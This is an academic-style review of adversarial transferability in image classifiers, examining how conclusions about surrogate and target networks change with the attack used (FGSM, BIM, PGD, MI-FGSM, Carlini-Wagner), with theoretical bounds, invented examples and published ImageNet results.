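# How far findings about adversarial transferability depend on the attack used

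## Transfer attacks and what it means for a finding to depend on them

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine learning model make a mistake. With image classifiers, the alteration is usually a faint pattern spread over the pixels. For example, a network may mislabel an altered photograph of a washing machine that a person would still recognize. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image built to fool one network also fools a second network that the attacker has never had access to, with different weights and sometimes a different architecture. Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in 2014, as Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) recount in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*.

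Many researchers have since asked what makes transfer more or less likely. For example, *Defense That Attacks* (2025) examines how transfer varies with architecture, type of training and model size, using 36 network architectures, each in an ordinary version and a version trained on adversarial examples. Such studies need an algorithm to generate adversarial examples, and most use only one or two. A different algorithm might have given a different result. If so, the finding depends partly on the algorithm, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a fact about the models alone.

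Training a classifier means computing a loss $J$, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability, and adjusting the weights down the gradient of that loss. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed, takes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and adjusts the pixels to increase the loss. This requires the network's weights. An attacker who lacks them for the model they want to fool (the target, or "victim" in many papers) computes the attack on another model, the surrogate, and hopes that the altered image also fools the target.

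The perturbation budget ε caps the change, usually for each pixel separately (a limit on the L-infinity norm). With ε = 8/255, no colour value on a scale of 0 to 255 may move by more than 8. Kurakin and colleagues kept most of their experiments at 16 or below because people see such changes as slight noise, if they see them at all.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, and it transfers far less often. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) found very little strong targeted transfer in its experiments. The formulas below are for untargeted attacks. For a targeted attack, the attacker puts the desired label into the loss and moves down the gradient instead of up.

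### The gradient attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. For a clean image $x$ with true label $y$,

$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y)).$$

FGSM uses the sign of the gradient because the budget limits the change to each pixel. If the loss were linear in the pixels, the best attack would change every pixel by the full ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. Real networks aren't linear over that distance, so FGSM often overshoots or moves in the wrong direction, and it fails on a good share of images even against the surrogate.

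The basic iterative method (BIM, also I-FGSM) repeats the step with a smaller size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\big).$$

Clipping resets any pixel that is more than ε from its original value to the nearest allowed value. Kurakin and colleagues, who introduced the method, changed each pixel's value by 1 per step. They set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which is 20 for ε = 16.

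Projected gradient descent (PGD) entered this literature with Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. In its usual form it is

$$x_0 = x + u, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\big),$$

where $u$ is random noise drawn uniformly from within the budget and Π moves a point that has left the allowed region to the nearest point inside it.

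BIM and PGD fool the surrogate nearly every time, but the examples they make tend to transfer poorly. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, put this down to a kind of overfitting: by greedily following the gradient, the attack ends up at a local maximum of the loss that is peculiar to the surrogate. Their remedy, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total of past gradients and steps in the direction of the total:

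$$g_{t+1} = \mu \, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_t, y) \rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

The running total starts at zero, and a step size of ε divided by the number of steps keeps the result within budget. With the decay factor μ at 1, the value they chose, the total weights all past gradients equally. Setting μ to 0 makes the method identical to BIM, because dividing a gradient by its length doesn't change the signs of its components.

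MI-FGSM is the simplest of many attacks that extend BIM to improve transfer. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a library and benchmark, implements most of its transfer attacks as BIM with one block of code replaced. Input-transformation attacks compute the gradient on an altered copy of the image. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes versions that randomly resize and pad the image, shift it, or scale down its pixel values. Feature-level attacks replace the classification loss with one that disrupts the activations of a middle layer, on the theory that different networks learn similar features. Ensemble attacks use several surrogates at once, for example by averaging their outputs before computing the loss.

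Some attacks look for the smallest change that fools the surrogate, instead of working within a fixed limit on the perturbation. DeepFool moves the image towards the nearest decision boundary and stops just past it. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises a weighted sum of the size of the change and a term that rewards misclassification, and a parameter κ sets how confidently the surrogate must misclassify the image. With κ at 0, any misclassification is enough. Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) found in *TREND* that such barely adversarial images seldom transfer because, they argued, the images are tailored to one network. Raising κ improved transfer but required a larger perturbation.

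### How much BIM and PGD differ

The BIM and PGD formulas are nearly identical. Mądry and colleagues wrote that the multi-step version of FGSM is "essentially projected gradient descent", and software libraries implement the two attacks accordingly. The library described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) implements BIM as PGD with the L-infinity norm and no random start. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists the same parameters for both, plus a single switch for the initial noise.

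Some papers give a second difference, namely that PGD projects where BIM clips. *TabAttackBench* (2025) has it in its definition of PGD, and so does *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020). For a per-pixel budget this is a mistake, because there the two operations are identical. Take a pixel that starts at 100 with a budget of 8, and suppose a step has carried it to 111. Clipping sets it to 108, and 108 is also the nearest permitted value, which is what projection means. (With a budget on the total Euclidean length of the perturbation, the L2 norm, projection shrinks the whole perturbation at once and the two do come apart.)

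A study that gets the same result with BIM and PGD has varied only the starting point. The loss, the sign step, the clipping and the reliance on one surrogate are the same in both attacks. Mądry and colleagues found that the starting point has little effect on how well the attack does against the network it is run on. They ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images of handwritten digits and small photographs, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The end points were far apart, in nearly perpendicular directions, so a random start does produce a different perturbation. Agreement between BIM and PGD therefore shows that a finding doesn't depend on one particular starting point, but it is weak evidence about whether the finding holds for momentum attacks, feature-level attacks or Carlini-Wagner.

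Loose naming makes the evidence look more varied than it is, because papers that report results for BIM and papers that report results for PGD may have tested the same algorithm. *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* (2018) uses the name PGD for an attack that starts at the clean image and cites Kurakin for it, which makes it BIM. Gu and colleagues likewise attribute the update that BIM and PGD share to PGD, without mentioning a random start. Ravikumar and colleagues list the two as separate attacks and include the random start in PGD.

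Conversely, attack names can hide differences in settings. Ravikumar and colleagues ran PGD for 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 8/255, enough to cover the distance from the clean image to the edge of the budget about thirteen times. Kurakin's 20 steps of one pixel level, with a budget of 16 levels, cover it only one and a quarter times. Two papers with these settings differ more in how far their steps can move the image, relative to the budget, than in where they start.

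### Two ways to count transfer

Suppose an attacker makes $N$ adversarial examples on the surrogate. Let $S$ be the set that fools the surrogate and $T$ the set that fools the target. Papers report one of two quantities under names such as transfer rate, fooling rate and attack success rate:

$$\text{rate over all examples} = \frac{|T|}{N}, \qquad \text{rate over surrogate-fooling examples} = \frac{|S \cap T|}{|S|}.$$

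Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in the benchmark *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, measure the fooling rate as the percentage of images that the target misclassifies. Ravikumar and colleagues count only images that fooled the surrogate. Gu and colleagues' survey uses both definitions, the first in its glossary and the second in its section on evaluation.

The choice can determine which attack looks better. In an invented example, both models correctly classify all 100 images before the attack.

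| | FGSM | BIM |
|---|---|---|
| Fool the surrogate | 60 | 100 |
| Fool surrogate and target | 30 | 40 |
| Fool the target only | 3 | 0 |
| Rate over all examples | 33% | 40% |
| Rate over surrogate-fooling examples | 50% | 40% |

On the same images, BIM scores higher on the first rate and FGSM on the second. FGSM fools the surrogate less often, but the second rate excludes those failures.

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports results close to this. It tests transfer between two copies of Inception v3 that differ in their random initialisation. Among examples that fooled the first copy, 56% of those made with FGSM and 46% of those made with BIM also fooled the second. Over all examples, the rates were 52% and 51%, so FGSM's lead shrank from ten percentage points to one.

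Dong and colleagues calculated success rates over all examples. For attacks made on Inception v4 and aimed at Inception v3, BIM succeeded on 35.8% and FGSM on 32.7%. But FGSM fooled the surrogate, Inception v4, on only 61% of the 1,000 images, compared with 99.9% for BIM. They don't report how many images fooled both models. If at least 219 of the 327 FGSM images that fooled the target also fooled the surrogate, FGSM would have the higher success rate among images that fooled the surrogate.

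Both counts are reasonable. As Kurakin and colleagues explain, the rate over surrogate-fooling examples describes an attacker who checks every image on the surrogate and sends only those that work, while the rate over all examples describes one who sends everything. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues for the conditional rate because the alternative mixes in the accuracy of the models and the strength of the attack on the surrogate. That is a fair point, but conditioning can mean that the two attacks are compared on different images. In the invented case, the 60 images on which FGSM succeeds are probably the easier ones.

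The same problem arises in comparisons between models. An adversarially trained surrogate is harder to fool, so changing the surrogate's training changes $S$ as well as $T$. The two rates may then support different conclusions about whether that training helped transfer.

The measured rate also depends on which clean images are used. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, the rate over all examples includes images that the target would misclassify without any attack, roughly 22% of them for Inception v3. This probably explains most of the gap between the 32% error rate of a targeted variant of BIM on that measure and its 13% transfer rate on the other. Dong and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing images that all their models classified correctly.

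### Level, size and sign

Suppose we measure transfer under three attacks, with and without some factor, such as a kind of data augmentation used to train the surrogate. The numbers are again invented.

| Attack | Without the factor | With the factor | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 60% | +20 points |
| B | 70% | 75% | +5 points |
| C | 70% | 65% | −5 points |

Attacks B and C transfer much better than A to begin with. This difference in level does not undermine a claim about the factor. If B had gone from 70% to 90%, the finding would still have held, only at a higher level. Differences in level are common throughout this literature because transfer-oriented attacks are designed to raise the level.

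The factor helps under both A and B, but the size of the effect differs. Someone who had run only A would report a large effect, while someone who had run only B might not report it at all. Some shrinkage is expected near the top of the scale, because a factor can't add 20 points to a rate of 95%. Comparing odds (successes divided by failures) is one way to allow for this. Under A the factor multiplies the odds by 2.25, which would lift a rate of 70% to 84%. The rate under B reached only 75%, so the ceiling explains some of the shortfall, but the effect is also weaker under B.

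The effect changes sign between A and C. The factor that helps one attack hurts the other, so "this kind of training increases transferability" is false as a general statement. Changing the scale of measurement cannot make it true, though a small reversal needs to be checked against noise. With 1,000 separate images per condition, a gap between 70% and 65% is about 2.4 standard errors, but with 100 images the same gap could easily be noise. These standard errors cover only the choice of images, and retraining the models from another random seed adds more variation.

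Attack dependence means that the size or sign of a factor's effect changes with the attack, and both kinds of change have been observed. Ravikumar and colleagues trained twenty copies of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, ten with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and ten with Adam, another common optimiser. They then measured how often examples that fooled one copy also fooled others in the same group. Under PGD, transfer was higher with Adam (98.2%) than with SGD (89.9%). Under Carlini-Wagner with κ = 30, it was much lower with Adam (25.1%) than with SGD (82.9%). For VGG11 with batch normalisation, transfer was lower with Adam under both attacks, by 34 percentage points under PGD and 78 under Carlini-Wagner, so only the size of the effect changed.

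The reversal for ResNet18 is too large to be noise, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the attack algorithm. PGD uses the same perturbation budget for every network, while Carlini-Wagner stops once the surrogate misclassifies the input with high confidence. For the Adam-trained networks, this took perturbations with an average L2 length of 0.27, compared with 0.99 for the others. Perturbations about a quarter as long would be expected to transfer less under any attack. Rescaling both sets to the same length would show how much of the reversal is due to the algorithm and how much to the budget.

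## What the theory of transfer says about the choice of attack

Theoretical work on transfer tries to use properties of two models to predict how well adversarial examples made on one will fool the other. It mostly studies gradient similarity, which is how closely the gradients of the two models' losses align, and smoothness, which is how little a model's gradient changes as the input moves. The attack gets much less attention. In what follows, $F$ is the surrogate, $G$ is the target, $J_F$ and $J_G$ are their losses, and $\delta$ is the perturbation that an attack on $F$ produces.

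### The first-order account

The simplest theory treats both losses as straight lines over the distance that the attack can cover. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, approximated the target's loss on the adversarial image as

$$J_G(x+\delta) \approx J_G(x) + \delta \cdot \nabla J_G(x).$$

The attacker has only $F$, and so picks the $\delta$ that most increases the same approximation for $F$. If the budget ε limits the L2 length, the best $\delta$ points along the surrogate's gradient, and the target's loss rises by

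$$\Delta J_G = \varepsilon \, \lVert \nabla J_G(x) \rVert_2 \cos\theta,$$

where θ is the angle between the two gradients at the clean image. The size of the target's gradient measures how vulnerable the target is to any surrogate, and cos θ is the gradient similarity.

With a per-pixel budget, FGSM is the best attack under this approximation. BIM and MI-FGSM would end at the same image, because the gradient of a linear function is constant and every step goes in the same direction. Transfer would therefore not depend on which of these methods is used, and any dependence we observe must come from what the approximation omits. Demontis and colleagues say that the approximation may hold for small perturbations, and for larger ones if the model is linear or has little curvature, for example because of strong regularisation.

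Demontis and colleagues add one quantity that does concern the search for $\delta$, which is how much the surrogate's loss at a point varies when the surrogate is retrained on a fresh sample of data. A complex surrogate's loss can have many local maxima, and an attack may stop at one that would be absent if the same kind of classifier were trained on other data. This is a reason to expect the algorithm to matter. But they compute the quantity at the clean image, so we can't use it to predict which local maximum a given algorithm would reach.

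### A lower bound with curvature in it

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, a paper on training ensembles whose members share few adversarial examples, replaced the straight line with a limit on how fast the gradient can change. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, adapted the result to study surrogates. Suppose that the attack fools $F$ with probability at least $p$, using perturbations of L2 length at most ε. Then the probability that both models classify the clean image correctly and both misclassify the adversarial one is at least

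$$p - (\gamma_F + \gamma_G) - \frac{\varepsilon(2-p) - c_F\,p}{\varepsilon - c_G} - \frac{\varepsilon\,p}{\varepsilon - c_G}\sqrt{2 - 2\underline{\mathcal{S}}},$$

with

$$c_F = \min_{(x,y)} \frac{\min_{y' \neq y} J_F(x+\delta, y') - J_F(x,y) - \bar\sigma_F \varepsilon^2/2}{\lVert \nabla J_F(x,y) \rVert_2}$$

and

$$c_G = \max_{(x,y)} \frac{\min_{y' \neq y} J_G(x+\delta, y') - J_G(x,y) + \bar\sigma_G \varepsilon^2/2}{\lVert \nabla J_G(x,y) \rVert_2}.$$

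The terms work as follows.

- The fooling probability $p$ is the attack's success rate on the surrogate. An example that fails there doesn't count as a transfer under this definition, even if it fools the target.
- The natural errors $\gamma_F$ and $\gamma_G$ are the shares of clean images that each model gets wrong. They lower the bound because the definition requires both models to start out correct.
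- $\underline{\mathcal{S}}$ is the lowest gradient similarity found anywhere in the data. At 1 the square root vanishes, and at 0 it is about 1.41.
- Smoothness enters through $\bar\sigma$, the largest dominant eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels) over the data. A smoother surrogate has a smaller $\bar\sigma_F$, hence a larger $c_F$ and a higher bound.
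- The budget ε limits the length of the perturbation. The allowance for curvature grows with its square, so smoothness counts for more at large budgets.

The proof starts from the fact that if the attack fools the surrogate $F$ on most images, $\delta$ must usually have a sizeable component along $F$'s gradient, unless the change in $F$'s output came mainly from curvature. $\bar\sigma_F$ limits how much curvature can contribute. When the gradients of $F$ and the target $G$ are similar, part of that component also lies along $G$'s gradient. The proof then uses a Markov-type inequality to get from the average size of this part to a probability that $G$ is fooled.

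The attack appears explicitly in the bound in two places, $p$ and ε. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a study should use an attack strong enough to make $p$ large, and they use PGD by default. On this reading, two attacks with the same budget and a 99% success rate on the surrogate are interchangeable, and the bound doesn't determine whether they would rank two surrogates in the same order.

Strictly, the attack also affects the bound through $c_F$ and $c_G$, which contain the losses at $x + \delta$. These constants are little help in comparing attacks, because both are extremes over the whole data distribution and $c_F$ can fall as the attack gets better at fooling the surrogate. If an attack fools the surrogate more confidently on every example, the surrogate's loss on the wrong label is smaller, which lowers $c_F$ and could weaken the guarantee.

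A more basic problem is that the bound is often below zero, in which case it guarantees nothing. If the surrogate and the target are the same network, every successful example transfers and the gradient similarity is 1. But $c_F$ is then a minimum with curvature subtracted, and $c_G$ is a maximum of the same quantity with curvature added, so $c_F$ can't exceed $c_G$, and some algebra shows that the bound is at most zero. For two different networks, Zhang and colleagues take $c_G$ to be small. If $c_G$ is zero and the attack ever fools $F$, then $c_F$ can't exceed ε, so the bound can be positive only when $\underline{\mathcal{S}}$ is above 0.5, which requires a similarity above 0.5 on every image.

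The proof also has a gap that matters for iterative attacks. It needs the curvature at some point between $x$ and $x + \delta$, but $\bar\sigma$ measures the curvature at images from the data. Yang and colleagues avoid this gap by bounding the change in gradient between any two inputs, which gives a larger constant.

So the lower bound is best read as a reason to measure similarity and smoothness. It can't predict a transfer rate, or whether smoothness will improve transfer more for one attack than for another.

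### An upper bound and what it assumes

Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, look at transfer from the side of a defender who controls the target. Building on an upper bound from Yang and colleagues, they cap the probability of transfer at

$$\frac{\xi_F}{m_F - \varepsilon B_F\Big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1+\overline{\mathcal{S}}}{2}}\Big) - \bar\sigma_F\varepsilon^2} + \frac{\xi_G}{m_G - \varepsilon B_G\Big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1+\overline{\mathcal{S}}}{2}}\Big) - \bar\sigma_G\varepsilon^2}.$$

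Here $\xi$ is a model's average loss on clean images, $m$ is its smallest clean loss for any wrong label, $B$ is a limit on the size of its gradient, and $\overline{\mathcal{S}}$ is the highest gradient similarity over the data. The cap depends on the attack only through the budget ε, so it covers every attack within that budget. This is useful to a defender, but the cap can't be used to compare those attacks.

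The formula assumes that ε is small enough to keep both denominators positive. This condition is severe because a single clean image that a network misclassifies with 99% confidence brings $m$ down to 0.01, and the whole effect of the perturbation must then stay below 0.01.

Zimmer and Karame use the cap to argue that a less smooth target resists transfer better. But a larger $\bar\sigma_G$ by itself shrinks the denominator and raises the cap, so their argument works only if gradient similarity falls at the same time. In their CIFAR-10 measurements, it does. With a fixed surrogate, the median similarity was around 0.25 for targets trained at high learning rates and approached 0 as the learning rate fell and the targets became less smooth. Even 0.25 is well below the 0.5 that the lower bound would need on every image. Similarity also has a limited effect on the upper bound, since moving $\overline{\mathcal{S}}$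 from 1 to 0 reduces the factor in brackets only from 2 to 1.71. The cap falls only if this reduction outweighs the effect of the added curvature, which the proposition doesn't establish.

This family of inequalities supports three recommendations. Yang and colleagues make the members of an ensemble smooth, with near-perpendicular gradients, to reduce transfer between them. Zhang and colleagues make the surrogate smooth to increase transfer. Zimmer and Karame make the target less smooth to reduce it. The first two are compatible because greater smoothness lowers the upper bound, which Yang and colleagues use, and raises the lower bound, which Zhang and colleagues use. Making the target less smooth directly raises the upper bound, so the third recommendation relies on the measured fall in gradient similarity. The actual transfer rate can rise or fall between the two bounds, and changing the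 attack could cause it to do so.

### Why iterative attacks pick up the surrogate's curvature

An iterative attack recomputes the gradient at every step, so its path depends on the curvature of the surrogate's loss, while FGSM uses only the gradient at the clean image.

Ignore the sign operation and the budget for a moment, and let $g$ be the gradient at the clean image and $H$ the Hessian there. The first step of size α moves the image by $\alpha g$. The gradient at the new point is roughly $g + \alpha H g$, so after two steps the image has moved by

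$$\delta_2 \approx 2\alpha g + \alpha^2 H g.$$

After $m$ steps, the term in $H$ has grown to about $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2 m(m-1)Hg$. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2020) uses this form to compare multi-step and single-step perturbations, and sets the single-step perturbation to $\alpha m g$ so that their magnitudes are similar.

The effect is easiest to see along the Hessian's eigenvectors, because moving along one doesn't change the gradient along the others. If the loss curves upward along an eigenvector, the gradient grows as the image moves, and the attack speeds up. If it curves downward, the gradient shrinks and the attack slows. Many small steps of total size $T = \alpha m$ multiply a gradient component along a direction of curvature λ by $(e^{\lambda T}-1)/\lambda$, while a single step of size $T$ multiplies it by $T$. For example, if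 $T = 1$ and the gradient has a component of 1 along each of two directions, with λ = 2 and λ = −2, the single step moves 1 unit along both, while the iterative attack moves 3.2 units along the first and 0.43 along the second.

*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) proves a related result for attacks that take many small steps. It defines the interaction between two pixels as the product of their changes and the corresponding entry of $H$, and shows that the sum over all pairs, $\delta^\top H \delta$, is larger for the multi-step attack than for the single-step one. The multi-step perturbation therefore relies more on pixels whose changes reinforce each other in the surrogate's loss.

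If the target's loss curves in the same way as the surrogate's, this does not hurt transfer, because the iterative attack has found a property that both models share. If the curvature is peculiar to the surrogate, the attack uses its perturbation budget on directions that have little effect on the target. Dong and colleagues attributed BIM's poor transfer to this kind of overfitting.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, ran BIM on ten pairs of VGG-19 networks and compared the surrogate's gradient with the target's at each successive image. After some initial steps, the gradients became less similar as the attack went on. The bounds above use the similarity at clean images, which is what FGSM relies on, but this overstates how similar the gradients are in BIM's later steps.

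Li and colleagues split the gradient into parts to find where the surrogate's and target's gradients disagree. In a network with ReLU units, which pass positive inputs and block negative ones, the gradient depends on which units are on and on the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct label. Substituting the target's version of either part into the attack improved transfer markedly. The probabilities mattered more in early steps, and the pattern of active units mattered slightly more at the end. Li and colleagues suggest that the attack pushes the surrogate's prediction further wrong than the target's, which makes the gradients differ, and that the next step then widens the gap. Their attack computes the gradient as if the change in a middle layer were smaller than it is, which keeps the surrogate's predictions less wrong. At 100 steps, its success rate was four percentage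 points above BIM's. Every surrogate and target in this analysis shared an architecture, so the relative importance of the two causes may differ for less similar models.

### A ten-coordinate example

Curvature can reverse a ranking of surrogates, as in this invented example. An image has ten coordinates, and the attacker may change each by an amount $d$ between −1 and 1. The target's loss rises by the sum of the ten changes. Surrogate A's loss rises by the sum of $d - 1.25d^2$ over the ten coordinates. Surrogate B is linear, and its slopes have the same size as the target's on every coordinate but the same sign on only eight.

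At the clean image, surrogate A's gradient is identical to the target's, while surrogate B's has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. B is perfectly smooth, while A's curvature has a magnitude of 2.5. A is therefore better on gradient alignment and B on smoothness.

All ten slopes are positive on A, so FGSM moves every coordinate to 1 and raises the target's loss by 10. On B it moves eight coordinates the right way and two the wrong way, which raises the target's loss by 6. BIM with steps of 0.1 starts in the same directions. But A's loss peaks at $d = 0.4$, where its slope, $1 - 2.5d$, reaches zero, so the attack stops there after four steps and raises the target's loss by only 4. On B the slope never changes, so BIM reaches the edge of the budget after ten steps and raises the target's loss by 6, as FGSM did.

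| Rise in the target's loss | From surrogate A | From surrogate B |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 10 | 6 |
| BIM, steps of 0.1 | 4 | 6 |
| PGD, steps of 0.1, at least 20 steps | 3 to 5 | 6 |

PGD gives the same result as BIM. Wherever a coordinate of A starts, it moves towards 0.4 and then steps back and forth across it, while each coordinate of B reaches the edge within 20 steps. A study that checked its BIM result with PGD would report that B is the better surrogate and that the finding is robust. MI-FGSM could favour either surrogate, depending on the number of steps. Its accumulated gradient carries A's coordinates past the peak to 0.8 before they turn back (assuming the zero gradient at the peak contributes nothing). With steps of 0.1, A leads by 7 to 6 after ten steps and trails by 5 to 6 after twelve.

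How much of this we would see depends on the budget. If the limit on each coordinate is 0.4 or less, FGSM and BIM produce identical perturbations. Between 0.4 and two-thirds, A stays ahead under both attacks, but its lead is smaller under BIM. Above two-thirds, A falls behind under BIM.

The example is unfair to BIM in one respect. FGSM overshoots A's peak so far that A's loss ends 2.5 below where it began. The image would probably not fool A, and a study that counted only surrogate-fooling examples would discard it. But the reversal doesn't depend on this. It also occurs if 1.25 is changed to 0.9 and B agrees with the target on nine coordinates. FGSM then gains 10 from A and 8 from B, while BIM gains 5 or 6 from A and 8 from B. FGSM raises A's loss by 1, and BIM raises it by about 2.8. If each surrogate is fooled once its loss has risen by 0.5, both attacks fool both surrogates every time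 with the same budget, but they still rank the surrogates in opposite orders.

The example depends on the target not sharing A's curvature. In the original version, if the target had the same loss as A, FGSM on A would lower that loss by 2.5 and BIM would raise it by 2. How often real pairs of networks differ in curvature as they do in the example is an empirical question.

### A bound that contains the adversarial example

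Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, give the attack a larger role. Ordinary learning theory asks how a model fitted to some images will do on new ones. They ask how an image fitted to some models will do on new ones, so overfitting the surrogate becomes overfitting in the usual sense. Their bound has the form

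$$\text{failure on targets} \;\le\; \text{failure on surrogates} + \text{sharpness} + \text{discrepancy}.$$

Failure on targets is an average over a distribution of possible target models. Sharpness describes the surrogates' loss around the finished adversarial example. At a sharp optimum, the attack's success drops quickly with small changes to the example. Discrepancy measures how much the surrogates differ from the targets in ways that affect an attack.

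Sharpness is a property of the point where the attack stops, and that point depends on both the surrogate and the algorithm. Two attacks may fool the same surrogate equally well and still have different guarantees, a difference the earlier bounds were poorly suited to expressing. Zheng and colleagues describe previous attacks as special cases that control only one or two of the three terms.

Most studies of transfer use a single surrogate model. The theory guarantees nothing in that case, because the derivation starts from a theorem with $n - 1$ in a denominator, where $n$ would be the number of surrogate models. The discrepancy term also involves target models that the attacker hasn't seen.

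If flatness is what makes adversarial examples transfer, a smooth surrogate should improve transfer more under BIM and PGD than under attacks designed to seek flat regions. On a smooth surrogate, any attack, including BIM, should stop at flat points. A flatness-seeking attack can find some flat regions on a rougher surrogate too, so it has less to gain from a smooth one. Testing this prediction would require running both kinds of attack on both kinds of surrogate in one experiment.

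## Experiments on architecture and model size

The theory does not settle whether the same networks would rank in the same order under two different attacks. Testing this requires experiments that keep the surrogates, targets and images fixed and change only the attack. Several studies have done this on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 categories.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues used four closely related networks: two copies of Inception v3, a third v3 with ELU activations instead of ReLU, and the larger Inception v4. They attacked 1,000 images with FGSM, BIM and a targeted form of BIM that aims for the label with the lowest probability under the surrogate. Each pixel could change by at most 16 levels out of 255, and the transfer rates here count only examples that fooled the surrogate.

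Under all three attacks, the activation function made almost no difference and Inception v4 was the hardest network to fool. Examples from the first v3 fooled the ELU version and the other ordinary copy at rates within two percentage points of each other under each attack. Examples from the v3 networks fooled Inception v4 47–52% of the time under FGSM, compared with 56–59% for other v3 networks. The corresponding ranges were 30–33% and 40–46% under BIM, and 9–10% and 11–15% under the targeted attack.

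Inception v4 was also the weakest surrogate under FGSM and BIM, but under the targeted attack it did about as well as the others. The ranking of the three v3 surrogates also changed with the attack. Against v4, the first copy was the worst of the three under FGSM and the best under BIM. But the gaps were only a few percentage points, and each rate was measured on a few hundred images, so the change in ranking could easily be noise.

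### Iteration usually favours a relative of the target

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, compared networks that differ much more, two from each of three families. VGG networks are plain stacks of convolutional layers, ResNets add shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it, and DenseNets feed each layer's output to all later layers in the same block. They attacked 5,000 images that every network classified correctly, using FGSM and BIM (five steps of 5 levels) with a budget of 15 levels. Rates are over all examples.

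BIM transferred better than FGSM for 22 of the 30 pairs of surrogate and target. The exceptions were the eight pairs with a VGG surrogate and a ResNet or DenseNet target. From VGG-16 to ResNet-18, for instance, FGSM succeeded on 35.2% of images and BIM on 26.1%. Wu and colleagues concluded that which attack transfers better depends on how similar the two networks are, though later benchmarks have compared FGSM and BIM on many more models.

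Their data also show how much it helps to use a surrogate from the target's own family. The table gives that surrogate's success rate minus that of the best surrogate from any other family.

| Target | Lead of the relative under FGSM | Lead of the relative under BIM |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | +10.1 points | +32.4 points |
| VGG-16 | +13.7 | +32.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | +2.3 | +29.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | +8.5 | +30.4 |
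| ResNet-18 | −0.8 | −6.6 |
| ResNet-101 | +2.5 | −11.2 |

For VGG and DenseNet targets, the best surrogate is a model from the same family under both FGSM and BIM, but its lead is far larger under BIM. With FGSM alone, one might have concluded that family matters little for DenseNets. We would expect the larger lead if models in a family share curvature, but Wu and colleagues didn't measure curvature, so this explanation is a guess.

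When the target is ResNet-101, the better surrogate depends on the attack. ResNet-18 beats DenseNet-161 by 3.1 points under FGSM but loses to it by 11.2 points under BIM. With 5,000 images, even the smaller gap is about three standard errors. For this target, choosing a surrogate from the same architecture family therefore worked better only under FGSM.

### Asymmetry between surrogate and target

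Transfer from network A to network B can be much easier than transfer from B to A. For example, the BIM transfer rate was 58.7% from DenseNet-121 to VGG-13 but 15.9% from VGG-13 to DenseNet-121. Wu and colleagues gave the second rate as 19.1%, which is the FGSM figure in their table. The published version of the study, *Towards Understanding and Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wu and Zhu, 2020), gives the correct 15.9%.

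The 2018 paper reports results for this pair under several other attacks. Some of these attacks average the gradient over noisy copies of the image at each step, which smooths out local bumps in the surrogate's loss.

| Attack | VGG-13 to DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-121 to VGG-13 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 19.1% | 47.6% |
| BIM, 5 steps of 5 levels | 15.9% | 58.7% |
| BIM, 100 steps of 1 level | 24.1% | 62.2% |
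| MI-FGSM | 28.4% | 68.7% |
| BIM with averaged gradients | 49.2% | 82.2% |
| MI-FGSM with averaged gradients | 60.9% | 86.7% |

The gap is in the same direction in every row and is always at least 25 points. Rates in different rows are less comparable, because the rows come from three experiments with different sets of images. Averaged-gradient BIM appears in two of those experiments with the same step settings, and its success rate from VGG-13 is 49.2% in one and 44.7% in the other.

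The reasons for the asymmetry seem to change with the attack. Under FGSM, VGG-13 is an easier target than DenseNet-121, by 6 to 11 points for examples made on the two ResNets. It is also a worse surrogate, by 14 to 20 points when the ResNets are the targets. Under five-step BIM, the surrogate gap grows to 37 to 40 points, but VGG-13 is no longer clearly the easier target. Examples made on ResNet-18 fool it more often than they fool DenseNet-121, while those made on ResNet-101 fool it less often.

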